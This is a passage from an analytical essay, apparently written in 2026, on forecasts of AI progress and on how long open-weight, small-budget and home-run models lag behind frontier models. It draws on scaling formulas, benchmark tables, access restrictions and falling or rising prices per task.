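In the fourth scenario, progress accelerates and AI can do almost any professional task on a computer, however long the task is. In the slower scenario, each doubling of task length takes 30% longer than the last. If one doubling took seven months, the next would take about nine and the one after about twelve.

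Even the stall scenario includes some improvement, because Hobbs and colleagues assumed that the length of task AI can complete would double from its 2025 level before levelling off. On software tasks, AI has already passed that level. METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and even the low end of its wide margin of error was above four hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumed.

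Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, about the level of performance they expected in 2030, but gave no probabilities. The experts' answers matched the two middle scenarios. Some considered a halt in progress plausible, and as a group they had little confidence in their ability to predict the pace of progress. The International AI Safety Report 2026 drew on these scenarios, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

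Hobbs and colleagues compare a possible stall in AI progress to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Drag increases sharply near the speed of sound, which made flying faster impractical. Concorde flew at more than 1,000 knots, but few people could afford a ticket, and airlines retired it in 2003 without a successor. Passengers could then no longer buy a supersonic flight, although engineers still knew how to build a supersonic plane.

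### Forecasts that were too low

Todd, who is also on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. On the two benchmarks in the table, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software task length at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most panellists) | Reached in April 2026 |
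| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most panellists) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was about the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, for the survey reported in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve problems like these. Their median answer was about 2054. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.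 In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too cautious. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread low scores. When a benchmark score is small and growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has reached 4% may be much closer to a good score than it looks.

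In January, Cotra made a similar compromise, forecasting a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra chose a higher number because recent growth might be faster. The forecast's 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after the previous best model and had already achieved more than half the doublings needed to reach 24 hours. In March, Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours but doubted that METR could make tasks hard enough to measure a time horizon that long, so the new forecast may be impossible to check.

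Expertise hasn't reliably made forecasts more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for a tournament about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their answers on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. In Todd's review of more recent AI forecasts, experts did better than superforecasters, but both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

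These forecasts underestimated progress, but the next ones may not. They all cover the same short period of unusually fast progress, and forecasters who now expect that pace could easily be too optimistic when it slows.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some well-known predictions have already failed in the other direction, by expecting too much too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 entries by September 2026. Only one of the five had come true, a prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The other four included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and Elon Musk, who expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by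 the end of 2025, and Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

One success in five is a poor record, but the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so the figure is weak evidence about forecasts in general. Todd found that AI company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

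Three of the four failed predictions were about AI doing people's work, while most of the forecasts that were too low were about tests. A radiologist's job includes much more than reading scans, so a hospital can't replace one just because a program scores well on a benchmark. Most forecasters on the institute's panel, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A school choosing software for next year can therefore expect the models to improve without assuming they will soon be able to run a class.

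### What the AI winters took away

AI research has gone through long slumps, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a scathing review of the field for a British research council, and Britain then stopped funding AI research at most of its universities. In the late 1980s the market collapsed for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed to run AI programs, as cheaper ordinary computers became good enough. Investors lost interest, companies failed, and many researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence".

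The methods survived the loss of funding. Developers still train language models with backpropagation, which researchers popularised in 1986 as a way of calculating how to adjust each number in a neural network. The LSTM, the design that transformers later replaced, dates from 1997, when neural networks were unpopular. Progress was slow and many promised products never appeared, but researchers didn't have to start again when funding returned.

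Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that another plateau would probably also be temporary. It could begin if AI failed to make enough money, or if researchers had to abandon the current type of model. Computers would keep getting cheaper, so progress might be very fast once somebody found a better method or investors came back. This is plausible, but it leaves open how long the plateau would last, and earlier slumps lasted for years.

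Another AI winter would affect users differently from earlier winters. The owner of a Lisp machine could keep using it after the manufacturer went bankrupt, until it broke. A ChatGPT subscriber has no copy of the model and would lose access if OpenAI closed and nobody took over the service. People who had downloaded open-weight models could keep using them.

### Who will have the better models?

None of these surveys includes a question about who will be able to use future models. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question involves access, but only because a system must be on sale at a limited price to count. An equally capable system that a company kept for its own staff would not count. A panellist who gives a late date may therefore expect slow progress, or may expect companies to keep the best systems private or charge too much for them.

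In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Some panellists expected a late date because they thought companies would hold back dangerous models voluntarily, leaving governments with less to do. Their late dates therefore don't mean they expected the public to have access to those models.

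The question also leaves out some restrictions. Two days after the survey closed, the US government issued the directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The shutdown didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. But a brief delay to a single model would count, even if everyone got a better one the following month.

In its next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how much money American chatbot users would want, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median estimate was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid (*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). These are estimates of how much access is worth to people who already have it. Panellists noted that a minority of heavy users pull the average up, and some predicted that a growing number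 of people would pay extremely high prices for access.

In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the UK Government Office for Science expects AI capabilities to keep rising. It argues that even after a sharp slowdown, people could get more out of AI by finding better ways to build it into products. Its five scenarios treat whether people can get and afford the models as a separate uncertainty. Access is widest in "Open Frontier", where progress slows, and limited in "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. The office doesn't estimate how likely either scenario is.

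## What theory says about how capabilities spread

In the British government's "Open Frontier" scenario, AI progress slows and access widens. Whether slower progress widens access depends on why it slows. If the leading companies only spend less, other developers catch up. But if better methods become harder to find, a small company may have to wait longer for today's best capabilities than it would have if progress had stayed fast.

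### The access effect and the performance effect

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons for such falls. Chips do more calculation per dollar, and better algorithms need less calculation for the same result. In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as

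performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into calculations, and f_a converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time, and together the paper calls them compute efficiency.

When compute efficiency increases, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford to reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model than before (the performance effect). The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied it to training data instead of compute.

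Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with different budgets: a company that spends enormous sums to lead the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can afford to train a model with a new ability, "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the leading company can train one first, then the moderate company, and eventually the individual. By then the leading company has a much better model, so all three developers' best models have improved but their ranking is the same.

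How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a thousand times more on the problem gains almost nothing, and smaller developers catch up. Some tasks stop benefiting from better models at a much lower level of capability. For example, an app that only has to recognise a fixed set of voice commands doesn't benefit from a model that understands rare words.

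Other tasks favour the leader. A driverless car has little commercial value until it is safe enough to sell, so the first company to pass that threshold may have the market to itself for a while. In financial trading or a lawsuit, the side with a slightly better model can win everything. Tucker and colleagues add that large companies can profit more than small ones from an improvement that everyone gets. If better AI makes customers use a service 5% more, that is worth far more to a company with a billion customers than to one with a thousand.

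### If the best methods stay secret

To keep the model simple, Pilz and colleagues assume that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They then explain why these assumptions are unrealistic. The largest budgets have grown quickly, and leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4. Google, Amazon and Meta design some of their own chips, which their teams can probably use earlier and more cheaply than outsiders can.

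If a company keeps a new method secret, its own models improve, but other developers' models don't get cheaper to train. Outsiders have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the method, or discover it themselves. Secrecy therefore weakens the access effect but not the leader's performance effect.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much secret methods matter. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, then separated the effects of compute, progress shared across the industry, and advantages particular to one developer. Shared progress reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 in about two years. The most efficient developer needed about a sixtieth of the compute that a typical small developer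 did.

Secret methods mattered less for the best models. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of their performance, and the compute behind the top-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold during the period. The compute that the major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared and secret methods contributed about equally to that drop. On this evidence, secrecy does more to slow the spread of good small models than to keep the leader ahead.

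The study leaves out reasoning models, though, and relies on outside estimates of the compute behind many proprietary models. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest influence at the frontier but became less dominant. Secret training methods may therefore matter more to the best models of 2026 than these figures suggest.

AI developers seem able to fix their weaknesses. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that 10 of 12 developers improved more in the abilities where they had been further behind the frontier. Some of this pattern may be chance, because an unusually low score tends to rise at the next attempt anyway.

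### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between rich and poor developers will eventually shrink even if the rich keep increasing their spending. "Meek" models are those trained or run on a small budget. The argument uses a standard formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next fragment of text:

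loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the number of calculations used in training. No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will choose. Because the exponent is small, extra compute helps less and less, and a developer needs almost 90 times as much to halve the part of the loss above 1.7.

The paper compares a developer who spends $1,000 on every training run with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year, and the leader's grows 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times. A thousand dollars buys about 10^20 calculations at the start, which puts both models 0.85 above the floor. After t years, the gap between them is

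gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap grows at first because the leader's loss falls faster. Later the leader is so close to the floor that it has little left to gain, while the small developer is still improving. Setting the slope of the gap to zero gives the moment when the leader's advantage peaks:

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57)

The logarithms of 14 and 3.92 are 2.64 and 1.37. Their ratio is 1.93, whose logarithm is 0.66. The denominator is 0.155 × 1.27, or 0.197, so the peak comes after about 3.3 years.

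| Years | Leader's spending compared with the small developer's | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | about 580 times | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The 3.3 years are counted from when the small budget could train one of the best models in the world. Gundlach and colleagues put that at 2017 for a budget of $1,000, so the leader's advantage over a developer with that budget would have peaked around 2020. For a developer with $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, the peak would fall in the early or middle 2020s. The date also depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the same formula gives about nine years instead of 3.3.

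A gap of 0.20 means the better model typically gives the correct next fragment of text, or token, a probability about 22% higher. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text a perfect judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and 30 after ten years. A person would need far more text, but the models still differ measurably.

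The small developer's wait also keeps getting longer, even after the gap in loss begins to shrink. Under the same assumptions, the small developer reaches the leader's one-year level 11 months after the leader does, and the leader's five-year level 4.7 years after.

### When a small lead still matters

Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their argument applies to newer ways of training. The argument relies on every model learning to predict the same body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. With reinforcement learning, a model can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain, so there may be no nearby limit to what it can learn. In 2025 this caveat was about new methods, but it now applies to much of what the leading developers do.

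Two models with similar loss can also differ greatly in ability. A model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict arithmetic well, but so little human text is arithmetic that learning them barely lowers its overall loss. In a contest, a tiny advantage may be enough. A sprinter who is a hundredth of a second faster than a rival may win most of their races. Gundlach and colleagues think a competitor with exponentially growing compute might keep extending its lead in such contests, at least until both approach perfect play.

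*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same MIT group, shows that whether the gap between rich and poor developers closes depends on what people measure. The gap eventually closes on a measure that has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, but lasts on one without a maximum unless the measure rises extraordinarily slowly with compute.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants as few mistakes as possible in between. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task. They model a small AI developer and the leading one, both starting at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, with growth factors slightly different from those in the earlier paper. After ten years, the small developer's model succeeds on 97% of one-hour tasks and the leader's on nearly all of them, so the first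 engineer hardly notices the difference. The difference matters more to the second engineer, because the small developer's model has a time horizon of about 67 hours, compared with more than 14,000 for the leader's.

Those horizons are illustrations, not forecasts, and they use the old seven-month doubling time. The distinction is more useful than the numbers. A cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a person who wants a strong opponent doesn't need a better computer, but someone entering a tournament between chess programs does. Similarly, a pupil learning algebra may eventually need only a small model, while a security engineer may need one as good as the attackers use.

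### How different slowdowns change the lag

The growth factors also give a rough estimate of how long a smaller developer must wait for today's best capabilities. None of the papers reports the following results, which are a simple calculation from their assumptions:

lag = ln(leader's budget / smaller budget) / ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

If efficiency rises 3.92-fold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget lags by 4.61 / 1.37, or about 3.4 years. If the leader spends $100 million and an individual spends $1,000, the individual's lag is 8.4 years. The table shows the lag for the developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget if efficiency grows more slowly.

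| Situation | Yearly gain available to the smaller developer | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency keeps improving and everyone benefits | 3.92 times | 3.4 years |
| Chips stop getting cheaper | 2.8 times | 4.5 years |
| Half of the algorithmic progress stays secret | 2.3 times | 5.4 years |
| Efficiency improves more slowly for everyone | 2 times | 6.6 years |
| All new algorithms stay secret | 1.4 times | 13.7 years |

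"Half" here means that a yearly gain of 2.8 is the product of two equal gains of about 1.67, and the smaller developer gets only one of them. The last row is an extreme case, because secrets rarely last that long.

If only the leaders slow their spending, by contrast, the gap ends up narrower than it would otherwise have been, and others can begin to catch up. The smaller developer still needs 3.4 years to reach today's best level, but its wait for later capabilities stops growing. If the leader's budget rises 3.57-fold next year, from 100 to 357 times the smaller developer's unchanged budget, the lag for the leader's next model is 4.3 years. If the leader's budget stays flat instead, the lag remains 3.4 years, or falls to 2.9 years if the smaller developer doubles its own budget in the meantime.

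The gap in loss changes less. Gundlach and colleagues tested what would happen if the leader's spending stopped growing after five years and found that it made little difference to this gap. In the example above, the gap after ten years would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

In practice, a fall in the leaders' spending could also slow efficiency gains, because small tests can miss the most valuable methods, as the LSTM and transformer experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest. A freeze in the leaders' budgets that also cut the yearly efficiency gain to a factor of 2 would lengthen the smaller developer's lag to 6.6 years.

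The estimate of 3.4 years also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers don't know precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. With the same hardware trend, that range gives a lag of 2.2 to 4.5 years. If small developers benefited from better algorithms only as much as the smallest models did in the LSTM and transformer experiments, the lag would be seven to eight years.

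That last figure is probably too pessimistic for a developer with a hundredth of a frontier budget, which is still a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so fairly small developers seem to have benefited from much of the progress. At that rate the lag is 3.6 years.

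### When the leader stops

The lag formula treats every developer as if it worked alone, but followers also learn from the leader's products and publications. If the leader stops, they have less to learn from. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two rival countries:

follower's progress = its own research + a fixed share of the gap

Gan uses a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the follower starts six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped advancing. Gan calculates that the follower would have to get 81% of its initial progress from the leader, closing about a tenth of the gap each month by copying. As the gap narrowed, the follower would have less left to copy and would depend increasingly on its own research.

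A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead. The exact numbers have little evidence behind them, but the mechanism is plausible and matters for what a pause would do. A company that has relied on copying could take much longer to close the last part of the gap than its current lag suggests, while one with its own strong research team might hardly slow down.

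### Training a model or buying the use of one

These lags apply to developers who train models from scratch, which very few people do. Everyone else can use a new capability as soon as a company offers it to them at a price they can afford. A school with no budget for training models may then have a better one than a company that spent millions training its own.

Gundlach and colleagues do a separate calculation for people who only run models. They assume that the effective size of the model a fixed sum can run grows ninefold each year. In a well-proportioned training run, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times as much training compute. Better training methods multiply this by another 2.8, so the effective training compute of the model a user can afford to run grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader's model.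 A user who can at first afford only a model with a hundredth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 1.7 years.

This is faster than the 3.4 years for a developer, but the estimate is less reliable. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation counts some improvements twice, and it assumes that prices will keep falling. It also assumes that somebody will train efficient models of every size and sell them to anyone who can pay. If the owner of the best model won't sell it or let others learn from it, the user's budget makes no difference.

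Buying access can therefore remove the lag immediately, but it leaves the seller in control. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the benefits and drawbacks of publishing weights, lists dangers of controlled access that its model leaves out, including surveillance, discrimination between customers, censorship and sudden withdrawal. The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 was an example of sudden withdrawal.

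Open-weight models help small developers catch up in a way that ordinary efficiency gains don't. Tucker and colleagues distinguish between improvements that multiply everyone's resources and those that add the same amount to each. If one developer has 1,000 units and another has one, doubling both leaves the first 1,000 times ahead, while adding 100 units to each leaves it about 11 times ahead. A downloaded model resembles an equal addition, because everyone can start from the same expensive training run. The benefit lasts only as long as someone keeps publishing models close to the frontier.

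The training lag still matters to people who will never train a model, because it determines what they can use if a seller cuts them off. They can switch with little loss if several companies have models of similar quality, but if only one company has a model that good, they have to fall back on whatever less wealthy developers can make, which could be years behind.

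## How long better models take to spread, and at what price

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which people could fall back on, had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January. The average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They used a generous test, counting an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When they required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag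 grew to six months. Dividing 8 points by the frontier's usual gain of 14 points a year gives a lag of about seven months.

Even seven months is surprisingly short. The same data include an estimate that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. If efficiency improves 3.92-fold a year, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute should lag by about 21 months. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. The GPT-5 compute estimate is speculative, but it would have to be roughly five times too high for the formula to fit. Moonshot probably gained from things the formula leaves out, such as better methods or training data written by stronger models.

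### Two models, measured several ways

A developer can announce an open-weight model before anyone can download it, so the lag should be measured to the day the weights are published. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Z.ai, another Chinese company, gave GLM-5.2 to its subscribers three days before publishing the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026).

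The table uses the scores that Epoch AI published on 1 September.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score (90% interval) | 157.3 (154.7 to 159.7) | 152.0 (150.2 to 154.0) |
| First closed model to score higher | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |
| Lag to publication of the weights | 4.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Lag at the two ends of the interval | 3.1 to 7.5 months | 6.1 to 8.3 months |
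| Points below the best closed model | 5.2 | 10.5 |
| Those points divided by 14 a year | 4.4 months | 9.0 months |

If K3's true score is at the bottom of its interval, GPT-5.2 Pro had already passed it in December 2025, but if it is at the top, no closed model did until GPT-5.5 Pro in April. The uncertainty is probably wider than this, because the closed models' scores have intervals too.

Dividing each model's gap by the frontier's rate of improvement hardly changes K3's lag but adds two months to GLM-5.2's. The frontier rose by more than 9 points in the seven months between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5, or about 17 points a year. At that pace, GLM-5.2's gap equals 7.4 months. This method is useful when the next closed model up is much better than the open one, but it is inaccurate when the frontier has recently moved faster or slower than usual.

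The scores also change each time Epoch AI recalculates the index. Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points below GPT-5.5 Pro in the May data and 10.7 points below in September's table. That 2.9-point increase equals two and a half months of progress, or more than half of the four-month lag. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Epoch also changed its method on 4 November, so subtracting a September score from Fable 5.2's 174 isn't safe.

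Indices from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, give shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older, on one of them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3 was 95 days behind on another when its weights came out. GPT-5.5 had been released exactly 95 days earlier. On the ECI, K3 also beats every closed model before GPT-5.5 except GPT-5.4 Pro, so its lag is nearly five months if that premium product counts and three months if it doesn't.

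Raschka also shows that the lag grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Launch-day figures therefore understate the lag. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, so a firm that won't use Chinese models has to accept about three more months of lag.

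### Benchmarks and real use

Epoch's researchers think their estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. This suggests that their developers tune them more heavily to public benchmarks. Counting unreleased closed models could widen the gap further.

Observers disagree about how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 is to the frontier. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But Mowshowitz argues in *On Kimi K3* that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice, and that after correcting for this, it may be no better than one would expect from a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind the frontier in mathematics and, in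 a British government test, in cybersecurity.

Results are more consistent on tests that developers don't usually train for. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones, which puts it four to seven months behind closed models. Earlier open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for such work at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Six or seven months is therefore a safer assumption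 than four for plans that depend on open-weight models.

The difference can be larger on particular kinds of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on an expert-graded test of professional work. On the usual Elo scale, that means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time at finding several facts in a million-token text, compared with 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

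Open models are still useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on. They say nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Usage data give some support to the claim that open models have become more useful. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August, measured by tokens, were open-weight. But OpenRouter passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, so its customers are people who shop around, and the figure leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

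A model well behind the frontier can also be good enough to matter. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Running a model on your own computer

An open-weight model at the level of K3 is far too big for a home computer. K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about fifty of the best gaming graphics cards, and its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists a server with Nvidia's B300 chips as compatible hardware. Most people who use K3 therefore pay a company to run it for them. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the licence lets anyone use the model internally for free, but a business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million in a year must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.2's licence has no such condition, so any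 host can compete on price.

Models small enough to run at home take longer to catch up. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, where OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about eight months before. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

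The lag looks longer in the 2026 scores. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which fits on such a card once compressed to half a byte per parameter, came out in April 2026 with an ECI score of 145.0. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score almost exactly a year earlier, though the interval around Qwen's score puts the lag anywhere from 8 to 16 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, was more than 15 months behind. The 2025 study used other tests, so these two models don't prove that the lag has grown, but a year is now a more realistic assumption than six months.

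### The price of last year's capability

People who need only a fixed level of capability can expect to pay much less for it each year. In 2025 Epoch AI tracked how quickly the price of matching leading models' earlier scores fell on six benchmarks. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines had all happened in the previous year, so it was unclear whether they would last.

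Later estimates of how fast prices fall are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It used the cost of running a whole benchmark, whereas Epoch used the price per token. The cost of a run is a better guide to a user's bill, because a reasoning model may have a low price per token but generate thousands of tokens before it answers. Mozilla calculated that the list price of the cheapest model in GPT-4's class fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about 3-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $33 in a year and $11 in two years. If prices fell 10-fold a year, it would cost $10 and then $1.

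Prices sometimes go up. On 16 August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices between 2.3- and 4.6-fold, which Mozilla describes as the first list-price rise for an open model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6. In its tests, K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6, but the output still cost about three times as much ($1,980 compared with $664).

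Anthropic's top models have become cheaper as they have become more capable. Mythos Preview, which the company offered to selected partners in April 2026, cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives prices of $8 and $40 for that model's newest successor. Submitting a 200,000-token book and receiving 20,000 tokens of commentary would have cost $7.50 in April and costs $2.40 now. Vetted customers can get faster answers by paying double.

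### The price of the best result

A lower price per token doesn't make the best available result cheaper if models use more tokens to get it. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit for each mathematics problem from 1 million tokens to 10 million, the models' results improved. At Mythos 5.2's output price, that change would raise the maximum cost of an attempt from about $40 to about $400. *The Price of Progress* likewise reports that, across the field, much of the recent progress on difficult benchmarks came from models that cost more to run.

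In July, Artificial Analysis published the average cost for each of several models to complete one of its test tasks. The table adds each model's ECI score from September.

| Model | Cost per task | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.04 | 149.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $0.32 | 152.0 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.94 | 157.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 161.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $1.80 | 157.7 |

GPT-5.6 Sol cost 26 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored 12 points higher, which is about ten months of progress at the usual pace. DeepSeek's model cost four cents a task and was nearly as good as GPT-5, the best model in the world the previous August. Even if its price rose 4.6-fold, it would cost less than 20 cents a task. But a higher price doesn't guarantee a better model, as Opus 4.8 shows. K3 has open weights but wasn't much cheaper than Sol.

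The high cost of the best results is a longer-lasting problem for some users than for others. In a newsletter, Epoch AI accepts that spending extra compute on each task is often more efficient than spending it on more reinforcement learning, provided the model can solve the task at all. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of performance then falls quickly, so the burden may not last. It does last for people who need the best results to keep up with rivals, such as a bank's security staff.

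### What customers are actually served

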